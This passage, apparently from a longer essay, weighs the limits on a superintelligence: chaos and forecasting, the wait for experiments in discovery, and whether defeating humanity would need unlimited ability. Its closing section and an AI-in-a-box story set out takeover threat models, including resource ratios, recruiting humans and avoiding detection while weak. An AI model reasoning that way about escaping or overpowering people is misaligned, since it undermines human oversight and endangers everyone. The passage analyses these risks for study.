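| Fundamental physics | The four limits on computing above | No known conflict |
| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace | Could delay a cure |
| Physical manipulation | Arrangements of matter that nobody can produce, and the time and energy that building takes | Could rule out some repairs to the body |
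| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge, imprecise measurement and limited control | Could hide a cause or make a treatment unreliable |
| Complexity | Classes such as P and NP | Could put the best treatment out of reach, but not necessarily a good one |
| Logic | Incompleteness and the halting problem | No known connection |

The table also leaves open whether a superintelligence could simulate a full human brain, or restore the climate and the variety of species to their pre-industrial state. Whether a computer could simulate a brain depends on how much detail the simulation needs. If 10¹⁵ operations a second capture everything that matters, today's supercomputers are already fast enough. Simulating every particle exactly would be far harder, because describing the quantum state of just 300 two-state particles can take 2^300 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody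 knows what level of detail between these extremes would be enough.

If a species died out without leaving any usable DNA or detailed description, even a superintelligent AI would lack the information to recover its genome and restore it exactly, although it might design something similar.

Biologists estimate that some bowhead whales, which are mammals like humans, live for more than 200 years. That makes a general physical barrier at the usual human lifespan unlikely, but it does not establish that any treatment would slow or reverse ageing in people, or how long it would take to find one.

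## Chaos and the limits of prediction

A forecast can fail even when the rules are known and the computing is easy, because nobody can measure the present exactly. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially and eventually ruin the forecast. A superintelligence would face this limit too. How much it would matter depends on whether the superintelligence has to forecast such systems or can deal with them in some other way.

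### How errors grow

Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles in a fixed time *d*. If it starts at *e*₀, then after time *t* it is

e(t) = e₀ · 2^(t/d).

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size *E*, such as the typical difference between two randomly chosen days. This happens at

T = d · log₂(E/e₀).

If *d* is one day and the first measurement is off by a thousandth of *E*, the forecast lasts about ten days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate extend it to 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement extends it to 30.

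In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could predict the future with certainty because it knew all the forces in nature and the state of everything at one instant. Heninger and Johnson reply that even if exact knowledge would give an exact forecast, a forecast of a chaotic system based on approximate knowledge does not stay even roughly accurate for long. Instruments have finite precision, computers round numbers, and heat and quantum effects add small disturbances.

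### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a post for AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) analyzes a simplified game of pinball. Three disks of radius *R* = 2 cm stand in a triangle with gaps of *L* = 5 cm between them. The ball moves without friction and loses no speed when it bounces. The player tries to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible.

1. Let *b* be the distance by which the ball's path misses the centre of a disk, and let θ be the angle of the point where it hits. Then *b* = *R* sin θ. A small error d*b* in the path changes the angle by dθ = d*b*/(*R* cos θ), which is at least d*b*/*R*.
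2. The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so its new direction is wrong by 2 dθ.
3. It travels at least *L* to the next disk. By then its position is wrong by at least 2*L* dθ, or (2*L*/*R*) d*b*.
4. With these sizes, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across. Over 12 bounces, an error of that size grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁸, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the next disk in the centre might miss it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

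| Error at the start | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the width of an atom | 11.9 |
| 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres | 22 |

Measuring ten times more precisely adds only log 10/log 5, or about 1.4 bounces.

Heninger argues that nobody could fix the ball's starting position more precisely than the width of an atom, even in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more precise. The principle, however, restricts heavy objects much less than light ones. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, it would allow a starting error as small as roughly 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres (the last row of the table). The limit of 12 bounces is therefore better understood as practical, since real balls and disks are made of jostling atoms. Heninger's main point still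 holds, because starting more than ten million times more precisely would add only about ten bounces.

### Weather forecasts in 2026

Weather seems to have a stricter limit than pinball. In the pinball game, each tenfold gain in precision adds the same number of bounces to the forecast, so the forecast could grow without end if precision did. The climate physicist Tim Palmer explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) why this is probably not true of the atmosphere. Errors in the position and strength of large low-pressure systems double about every three days. Errors in the clouds within them double faster, and errors in the small eddies within the clouds double faster still. The small errors then spread to the larger scales.

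Forecasting models divide the atmosphere into boxes and treat the air in each box as uniform. Suppose that a model with perfect observations can forecast seven days ahead. Halving the width of its boxes removes the largest of the errors that the boxes cause. The remaining errors are on a smaller scale, and if they grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again. Even infinitely many halvings would give only

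7 · (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed this kind of limit in 1969. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the limit strictly follows from the equations of fluid flow. He puts the average limit at around two weeks, but some weather patterns are predictable for longer than others. Forecasters estimate how long a pattern is predictable by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and seeing how quickly they diverge.

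AI has improved forecasts within this range. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing regular forecasts from AI models in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI models' errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of its physics-based model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain and snow, the improvement gives up to one extra day of warning. Heninger and Johnson estimated in 2023 that forecasts were useful up to about ten days ahead, so such gains extend that range only slightly.

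One experiment challenges the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts from 2020 to make the forecasts as accurate as possible. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

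The adjustments relied on knowing how the weather had turned out, which no forecaster knows at the time. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such starting conditions in advance. When they tried the adjusted conditions in a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% after four days. This suggests that the adjustments partly made up for GraphCast's faults instead of describing the real atmosphere more accurately.

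AI models may also underestimate how fast errors grow. Palmer describes a test by Tobias Selz and George Craig, who made the starting errors a thousand times smaller than usual. The small-scale errors then grew rapidly in physics-based models, as theory predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) limits its findings to large-scale weather for a similar reason. Its version of GraphCast uses a one-degree grid (about 110 km at the equator), which is too coarse to show smaller processes. The two-week limit may be too low for large weather patterns, but nobody has yet beaten it reliably with a real forecast.

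### Predicting a human brain

Heninger and Johnson conclude that unlimited cognitive ability would not give unlimited skill in dealing with the world. This is well supported for forecasting. In a chaotic system, a far more intelligent forecaster may predict only slightly further ahead than people do. Heninger and Johnson also suspect that important parts of human behaviour are unpredictable in this way, but this is much less certain.

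AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the idea to a story about an AI locked in a box. The AI says something to its keeper that slightly changes the keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation, which starts a chain of events that ends with tiny factories capable of killing everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because some step in it would depend on a chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson, who wrote the page, had heard this story but never found it in writing, and they acknowledge that few people's worries about AI depend on it.

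In a companion page, AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), they review the evidence for chaos in the nervous system.

| Scale | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Single neurons | Some neurons, including one in the spiny lobster, can switch between regular and chaotic firing. |
| Small networks | In connected neurons from guinea pigs, uncertainty doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds. |
| Sense organs | The retina's response to a flashing light becomes chaotic above 15 flashes a second. |
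| Whole brain during an epileptic seizure | Activity is clearly chaotic, and uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. |
| Whole brain in normal use | Researchers disagree about whether recordings show chaos or noise. |

On this basis, AI Impacts claims that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would not match the original's chaotic activity for more than a second. That looks slightly too short for the whole brain, because at the rate measured in seizures, an error of one part in a million takes 20 doublings, or six to ten seconds, to reach full size. Either way, nobody could use such a copy to predict every neuron's activity throughout a conversation.

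The evidence on whether normal brains are chaotic is unsettled, and a researcher quoted by RIKEN (2024), a Japanese research institute, said the question is "still a debate". Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of twenty people over 3 to 12 days. Their brain networks formed stable states that predicted what they were doing, with bursts of chaotic activity when their behaviour changed. The neuroscientist Kanaka Rajan says in The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* that neural circuits can reduce their own chaos when a person pays attention to something.

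Chaotic neurons do not necessarily make a person's decisions chaotic. AI Impacts itself calls the strong version of the claim "clearly false", because people can predict some human behaviour long in advance. For example, someone who promises to come to dinner on Friday will usually come.

Heninger and Johnson think chaos might make people harder to manipulate, because a superintelligence could not try thousands of sentences on an exact simulation of someone and pick the one that works. But good salespeople and fraudsters have never had such a simulation. They use rules of thumb and adjust what they say as they watch the other person react. A superintelligence could do the same, probably better. AI Impacts suggests that the limit on persuasion may be fairly low and proposes comparing it with the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, but did not make the comparison. The evidence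 for chaos in the brain does not show where the limit is.

They also suggest that general AI may be harder to build if human thinking depends on chaos. This matters for anyone who plans to copy a particular brain, but less for other kinds of AI because, as one reader pointed out, a machine that needs unpredictability can use random numbers.

### What stays predictable

A chaotic system can have predictable averages. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Some slow changes are predictable too. ECMWF reports that its seasonal forecasts correctly predicted the 2024 change from El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, to the cooler conditions of La Niña. Its seasonal forecasts for 2025 were only modestly successful.

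Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of chaotic systems often remain predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. But they say that even the statistics can be impossible to forecast in two kinds of system. In the first, the averages change unpredictably over time. The second can settle into one of several kinds of behaviour, each with its own averages, depending on how the system starts.

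Good odds are often enough to make a decision. Relief agencies used to wait for a disaster before sending food and medicine. Palmer describes how some now send them when the forecast probability of extreme weather passes a threshold chosen in advance. If sending supplies early costs *C* and saves *S* when the disaster happens, an agency gains on average whenever

p · S > C,

where *p* is the probability of the disaster. If supplies cost $1 million and would prevent $5 million of damage, the agency should send them whenever the probability is above 20%. It will sometimes send them for nothing, but it will do better over many decisions than an agency that waits for certainty. A superintelligence with more accurate odds could do better still.

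### Steering without a long forecast

A thermostat works without a weather forecast because it reacts only to the room's current temperature. One of the experts in The Transmitter similarly notes that people live comfortably in heated houses even though they cannot control the weather outside.

The same method can work in a system where errors grow exponentially. Suppose a machine has to hold a lever at zero. Any deviation doubles every second, and the machine can measure and correct the lever's position to within 0.1 mm.

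| How often the machine corrects the lever | Largest deviation |
|---|---|
| Every second | 0.2 mm |
| Every 10 seconds | 10 cm |
| Only once, at the start | About 105 metres after 20 seconds, if the lever could move that far |

The machine that corrects the lever every second doesn't need to predict where the lever would be in 20 seconds. It only has to keep each new error small until the next correction. People do this when they balance a broomstick on one hand, and fast control systems do it in experimental fusion reactors, where hot plasma would otherwise quickly escape.

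The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied this trade-off in 2021. In their model, short-range forecasts can be much more valuable than long-range ones if people can adjust their plans as they go.

Heninger's pinball post also contains evidence for this reply. He writes that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. But he also describes how professional players succeed by catching the ball with the flippers, then aiming at ramps that score points and return the ball to the flippers. They mostly avoid the part of the machine where the ball's movement is chaotic. One critic of the post replied that the calculation sets no limit on a player's score, and that 120 bounces would have supported the same conclusion as 12. The critic is right about the score, because Heninger's calculation only shows a limit on how far ahead anyone can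 predict the path of an untouched ball.

A player free to break the rules would have more options, such as guiding the ball with a magnet. AI Impacts expects intelligent planners in general to remove chaos where they can, because chaos makes planning harder. Traffic engineers, for example, already try to design roads on which cars flow smoothly.

### When control fails

AI Impacts explains that control works only if the controller can influence the system in the same way as the disturbances do and acts before the errors have grown too large. The controller also needs enough power to correct the errors, which a thermostat with a weak heater lacks. If the machine with the lever can act only every ten seconds, its corrections come too late.

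Weather control has failed so far for similar reasons. In the 1940s John von Neumann and the engineer Vladimir Zworykin proposed to predict the weather by computer and then use the predictions to control it. Forecasting succeeded, but attempts at control have mostly failed. In 1947 an American project dropped 80 kg of dry ice into a hurricane to weaken it. The storm then turned about 130 degrees and struck Georgia. It might have turned anyway, and nobody could rerun it without the dry ice to find out. A later project tried for decades to weaken hurricanes, without success.

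In principle, chaos makes a system easier to steer, because a small push at the right moment can have a large effect. But the controller has to know which push will have the effect it wants, and it has to keep measuring and correcting or the system will drift off course again. A superintelligence with many more sensors and faster responses might manage this for some storms, but no existing result shows whether this is feasible.

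The brain could be even harder to control precisely. If its activity amplifies disturbances at the scale of atoms, a controller would need to make corrections at that scale, in the right places inside the skull, many times a minute or even many times a second. But doctors can use electrical stimulation to reduce tremors and seizures without controlling each neuron, just as a person can persuade someone without controlling every thought.

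Other agents can also interfere. A small push at the start of a long chain of events has little effect if people notice the change and correct it. The AI in the box would have to influence everyone along the chain, including people trying to stop it. This would be easier if it kept watching and adjusting its plan, but then it would need continuing access to the world outside the box.

### Limited foresight and large headroom

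Heninger and Johnson's argument shows that headroom is small for some forecasts, but not that it is small for most tasks. One reader pointed out that an AI might one day do the work of ten trillion unusually capable people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal. Such an AI would be far more capable than humanity is today, even though it could not forecast next month's weather in detail.

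Another critic noted that a simple version of the argument, that chaotic systems are common and plans require prediction, would imply that people cannot achieve much either. Yet people have sent astronauts to the Moon and live through winters in Antarctica. They found parts of the world that are predictable enough, and built machines and shelters that protect them from much of the rest.

AI Impacts also lists three reasons why the argument about headroom might be weaker than it first appears. Many important systems are too complicated for anyone to prove that they are chaotic. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant, and a controller can sometimes choose which chaotic pattern occurs. AI Impacts also rejects Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's claim that people with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence, arguing that people are bad at many things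 that do not seem inherently unpredictable and that intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

To show that a superintelligence would be only slightly better than people at a task, someone would have to show that the task depends on a chaotic system, that people already forecast that system nearly as well as possible, and that no plan could avoid or control it. These conditions nearly hold for forecasting next month's weather, but not for designing a building to withstand it.

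## Discovery by thought and by experiment

Long weather forecasts fail because nobody can measure the atmosphere precisely enough. In much of science, nobody has made the relevant measurement at all. A superintelligence could think very quickly about existing data, but what it could discover, and how soon, depends on how much of discovery is thinking rather than waiting for experimental results.

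### Kelly's case against thinkism

Kelly's 2008 post on The Technium was a reply to people who hoped that a superintelligence would cure death soon after it arrived. Kurzweil, he wrote, was taking 250 pills a day so that he might live to 97, an age he would reach in 2045. Kelly argued as follows:

1. Nobody knows how cells age, and the published literature does not contain enough data to work it out.
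2. The missing data have to come from experiments.
3. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed.
4. However fast a mind thinks, it therefore has to wait for results and cannot cure ageing by reading and reflecting.

He made the same point about physics. Without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles. No AI could study the records of past fission experiments and produce working nuclear fusion in a day.

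Kelly argued against the idea that progress would be instant, but he had no doubt that AI would speed up science, and he expected it to ask questions that no human would ask. Because a mind cannot solve a problem that requires data it cannot get, his argument also counts against unlimited ability, though not against superhuman ability.

The first step is the hardest to defend. No person has read and remembered all of biology, so nobody knows what someone who had done so could infer. The third step is also questionable, because there may be quicker experiments than the ones people run now. Anissimov challenges both steps in *Think Twice*.

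### Evidence that people already had

Anissimov lists inventions and discoveries that came long after their ingredients were available. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. Lenses were widespread by about 1280, yet nobody discovered cells until 1665. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a geared astronomical calculator, in about 100 BC, and nobody made gearing as complex for more than 1,400 years.

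A missing idea can hold up progress for centuries. Anissimov's examples do not show how often this happens, because he chose them for their long delays and some of the inventions needed more than an idea. A good microscope, for instance, also requires clear glass and accurate grinding.

General relativity is a better-documented case. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein explained the difference in 1915 with a new theory, 56 years after the evidence became available.

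Anissimov also argues that a good mind needs surprisingly little data. In one study, half of the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon made of only six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits. But they already knew his face, and picking one face out of a million familiar ones takes only about 20 bits. Learning a new face in detail takes far more than 168. Scientists often can't choose from known candidates in this way, because nobody has yet thought of the right answer.

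### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made a much bolder claim about small amounts of data in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 story set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to change, about one every second, and each becomes 256 times brighter or dimmer. After a month and a half the changes stop, and people have received 4,194,304 bits. They work out that the bits form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

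Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, although it might still prefer Newton's theory.

He accepted that finite data limits what anyone can infer. One more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with.

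This limit is very generous. Suppose a theory starts with a weight of 2^(−K), as in AIXI's prior, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. About K bits of evidence in its favour would make it a serious candidate. A theory with a 10,000-bit description would need roughly 10,000 bits of evidence, and one webcam image of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, contains 7.4 million bits. But only bits relevant to the theory count as evidence.

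titotal, the blogger who played Stockfish with extra pieces, is a computational physicist, and he argues that hardly any of them are. He considers two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. By Newton's law, the attraction between them is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

In ten seconds this force would move each apple about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ metres, or roughly a millionth of a pixel if the picture is a metre wide. (titotal's own figure is about thirteen times smaller, apparently because he did not divide the force by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple more than seven billion times as hard.

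The webcam would show apples falling side by side at the same rate without approaching each other. To an observer who knows nothing about the Earth, this looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To keep the idea, the observer would have to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in view. An accelerating spaceship would explain the frames more simply. According to Einstein's theory of general relativity, no experiment in a small enough closed room can distinguish being in that spaceship from being on a planet's surface.

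A weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim is easier to defend. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* suggests that a large team could deduce something like Galileo's law, by which the distance fallen grows with the square of the time, from one or two frames. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest has fallen 0, 5.45, 21.8 and 49.05 mm in the first four frames. Two frames give only a speed, three give an acceleration, and a fourth is needed to check that the acceleration is constant. So a handful of frames is enough, but one or two are not. Further frames soon add little, and titotal asks what frame 2,001 could add to the first 2,000.

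He illustrated his post with one picture of an apple and one of grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics. The programs that made them included neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity, so nobody could have deduced either theory from the pictures.

Yudkowsky wrote only that the machine would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, but titotal takes him to mean that it would give the theory a decent probability. A mind with enormous computing power might well list general relativity among countless other theories, since the mathematics does not depend on any observation. Ranking it higher takes the right kind of evidence, such as laboratory measurements of the attraction between masses, which nobody would collect by accident. Henry Cavendish made them using a 160 kg ball and a delicately hung rod inside an enclosure that kept out the wind.

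*That Alien Message* contains more experimental work than its moral suggests. The physicists have to make major changes to their best theory after the third picture. Later, people learn alien physics from the aliens' research papers and order proteins from the aliens' laboratories. A real superintelligence would start with centuries of published experiments, so it would be much better placed than an observer with three frames. titotal expects that an AI with the same information people had would work out the laws of physics far faster than they did, but that it would still need the experiments that produced that information.

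### Faster and better-chosen experiments

*Think Twice* proposes four ways to get results sooner: running each experiment faster, making it smaller, running many at once and choosing the most useful ones. Some of this is already routine. Anissimov describes a robot that tests 1,536 compounds in a single cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, less than a drop in total. He imagines warehouses full of such machines and suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand.

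That ratio is realistic for problems with the right structure. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 genes causes a disease, and that each experiment takes a month and can test any group of genes together.

| Strategy | Experiments | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Test one gene after another | Up to 1,023 | Up to 85 years |
| Test every gene separately, all at once | 1,024 | 1 month |
| Test half of the remaining genes each time | 10 | 10 months |
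| Test ten overlapping groups, all at once | 10 | 1 month |

For the last strategy, the researcher numbers the genes from 0 to 1,023 in binary, using ten digits for each. The first experiment tests every gene whose first digit is 1, the second does the same for the second digit, and so on. A positive result means 1 and a negative result means 0, so the ten results give the number of the gene responsible.

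Good design greatly reduces the cost and time here, but every strategy still takes at least a month. Real diseases are harder because many genes can act together and results are noisy.

Simulation could in principle remove the wait for experiments. In his later essay, Kelly replied that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. He agreed that simplified models help researchers choose the most promising experiments, but somebody still has to check the models against reality.

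Kelly is right about complete simulations, but most questions don't need them. Astronomers can calculate a planet's position centuries ahead in a fraction of a second because they can ignore nearly everything about the planet except its mass, position and velocity. Anissimov expects a superintelligence to find many more such shortcuts, verify them, and then run them millions of times faster than the real process. He agrees that verifying them takes physical experiments, so the disagreement is about how many. Nobody can know that for a field like ageing before finding the shortcuts.

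Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins in minutes, whereas measuring one in a laboratory can take months or years. The program learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had already measured over decades of experiments.

### Amodei's middle position

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, tries to estimate the balance between thought and experiment. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and runs as millions of copies. He rejects the view that it would solve every problem in seconds or days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He also rejects the view that it would add very little.

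Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does not help. The marginal return to pilots is then zero. Amodei proposes likewise asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He lists five factors that can limit the return to intelligence.

| Factor | Example | What more intelligence could do about it |
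|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Replace some animal experiments with quicker ones on cells |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | Help build a larger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity is chaotic | Predict only slightly further ahead |
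| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have legal requirements | Improve the trial system, within ethical limits |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei therefore expects these factors to hold AI back severely at first, and AI to find ways around many of them over time.

He estimates that AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of progress in the field. Examples include genome sequencing and CRISPR, a method of editing genes. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for three reasons. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could have been made years earlier. Successful projects are often small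 and poorly funded, so a lack of money doesn't seem to be what limits discovery.

These clues are reasonable, but Amodei's main example is weaker than he makes it. He writes that biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Researchers first saw these repeated DNA sequences in 1987 without knowing what they were for, and it took until 2007 for an experiment to confirm that they help bacteria resist viruses. Part of the 25 years was therefore spent on experiments, and a cleverer biologist in 1987 would still have needed their results.

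Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Progress of 1,000 years in ten has the same average rate as 100 years in one, but it leaves more time for experiments that build on one another. If each round of experiments takes three months, ten years has room for 40 rounds and one year for only four. Millions of AIs could make each round far more productive, but they couldn't fit in more rounds without making the experiments shorter.

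Amodei applies the same reasoning to clinical trials. Many are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. By a common rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about 16/*d*² patients, where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with a *d* of 0.1 needs 1,600 patients in each group, while a strong one with a *d* of 1 needs 16. Better drugs would therefore shorten trials, even under the same rules. He points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, and thinks two months would have been possible.

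LessWrong commenters on Amodei's essay mostly found him too cautious. One objected that he seems to assume AIs will remain only slightly smarter than the best humans for the whole 5 to 10 years. Another asked how anyone could be confident that a bottleneck can't be bypassed when AIs could devote more intellectual labour to it than civilisation has ever devoted to any topic. A third suggested that humanlike robots alone could speed up laboratory work at least tenfold.

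Amodei had partly answered the first objection in a note. He expects AI to keep improving itself, but with less benefit from each improvement as other factors become the limit. The second objection is fair, since his list does not prove that any particular bottleneck will last, but the objection doesn't show that a way around exists either. Robots would reduce delays caused by human handling, but they wouldn't make cells divide faster.

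### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing shows how much the waiting matters. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the time allows. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a research project takes ten years, four of thinking and six of experiments. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the four years shrink to about a day and a half, but the project still takes just over six years. With *p* = 0.4 and *s* = 1,000, the formula gives a speedup of 1.67. Infinitely fast thinking would give almost the same result.

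The outcome changes if better thinking also reduces the amount of experimental work:

| Thinking | Experiments | Total time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | 1 |
| 1,000 times faster | 6 years | 6.004 years | 1.67 |
| 1,000 times faster | 3 years | 3.004 years | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times faster | 1 year | 1.004 years | 10 |
| 1,000 times faster | 5 weeks | About 5 weeks | About 100 |

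On these assumptions, a tenfold speed-up like the one Amodei predicts requires AI to cut the experiments from six years to one, so most of the time saved would have to come from the laboratory. The four-to-six split is only an illustration, and the real split varies greatly between fields. If a project is 99% thinking, making the thinking 1,000 times faster makes the whole project about 91 times faster.

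Amdahl's law applies to a single project, but a field can run many at once. If AIs start ten times as many projects, and each takes six years, the field will eventually produce ten times as many results a year. The first results will still take six years, though, and a discovery that depends on two earlier ones in sequence will take 18. A patient who needs one particular cure may therefore not get it any sooner, even if the field produces more cures overall.

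### Mathematics, software and biology in 2026

Results so far fit this pattern. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements, and all but one come from mathematics, software or chip design, where a computer can do much of the checking. The list includes the Navier–Stokes proof, the candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, faster methods of multiplying matrices, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the advantage that quantum computers have over ordinary ones. The selection may partly reflect what interests computer scientists, but the ease of checking probably matters too.

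A mathematical proof needs no outside data. The proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is in Lean, as are many of the manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026, so a computer can check them. OpenAI warned that results not checked this way could contain errors. Mathematicians have to read those arguments themselves, so AI can produce such results faster than people can confirm them.

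Software is similar when somebody has already specified what the program should do. An AI that translates a program into another language can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. An AI that looks for security flaws can test whether an attack works, and the one that searched Linux also validated the flaws it found and drafted repairs. Finding out whether people want a new program is much slower, because they have to try it first.

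The exception on the list comes from biomedicine. Several AIs propose new uses for existing drugs, and the proposals compete in a tournament. This speeds up the thinking, and starting with existing drugs saves time because doctors already know much about their safety. But only tests in cells, animals and patients can show that a winning proposal works.

The time one check takes also determines how often a researcher can try something, learn from the failure and try again. The times for the biological experiments below are examples within the ranges Amodei gives.

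| Kind of check | Time for one check | Successive attempts in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computer check of a proof or program | 1 minute | 525,600 |
| Experiment on cells | 1 week | 52 |
| Experiment on animals | 3 months | 4 |
| Study of patients | 2 years | Half of one |

AI systems benefit from quick checks in training too, because developers can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward the answers that pass. Genewein and colleagues expect even purely digital researchers to spend time waiting for experimental results, though less when the experiments run on computers.

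### Which problems wait for data

Thought alone is enough to prove a theorem that has a proof, and to write a program whose behaviour somebody can specify exactly. It is also enough to answer some questions about nature, when researchers have already recorded the decisive evidence but nobody has understood it. Mercury's orbit was one example. There may be many others in biology, where no person can read more than a small part of what researchers publish, but nobody can count them in advance.

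Other questions remain open even after someone has thought of the right answer, because the answer still has to be tested. General relativity also predicts that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. Einstein had the theory in November 1915, but astronomers could photograph stars that close to the Sun only during a total eclipse. They confirmed the prediction using photographs from the eclipse of May 1919. Greater intelligence could not have made an eclipse happen sooner, though a civilisation with space telescopes would not have needed one.

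Ageing probably involves both kinds of question. Kelly expects a cure to take many generations of experiments on living organisms. Anissimov replies that doctors may not need to understand ageing completely if they can repair the damage faster than it builds up. He adds that present knowledge might already be enough to develop such repairs. If he is right, a superintelligence could design a treatment quickly.

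Researchers would still have to find out whether the treatment worked, and a 90-year-old who took the first dose would need another 60 years to reach 150. They could get earlier evidence from laboratory worms, which live for about three weeks, and then from mice, which live for two or three years, but many treatments that work in animals fail in people. They could also measure signs of ageing in patients' blood and tissues, once they knew which signs reliably predict a longer life. Amodei acknowledges in a note that AI might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years without anyone being sure that it had.

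## Whether defeating humanity would take unlimited ability

An AI that had to wait years for experimental results could still be dangerous. To kill or permanently disempower everyone, a superintelligence would have to defeat humans, who have limited resources and make mistakes. It would not have to cure ageing, forecast next month's weather or break every code.

### What the argument needs

The argument for catastrophe has roughly four premises:

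1. Some AI pursues goals that conflict with human survival or human control.
2. It has enough access to the world to act on those goals.
3. Its advantage in ability makes up for everything that people can use against it.
4. People do not notice and stop it while it is still weak.

Only the third premise concerns how able the AI must be, and the ability it requires is finite. Suppose people control *R* times as many resources as the AI, and the AI gets *A* times as much out of each unit as people do. In the simplest model, the AI wins if *A* is greater than *R*. An AI that starts with 1% of the world's resources would have to be more than 99 times as effective per unit as the people who control the other 99%.

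The threshold falls if the AI can recruit people. If it gains control of half of the other 99%, it has 50.5% against 49.5%, so it needs to be only about 0.98 times as effective as its opponents. This suggests that the ability to recruit could matter more than the ability to fight, though the model leaves out luck, surprise and geography.

### Advantages short of unlimited ability

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that was strongly superior in one or two respects might be able to defeat humanity. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that groups of humans have repeatedly come to dominate others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning, although the brains on both sides were alike. AIs would also be faster than humans and could be copied.

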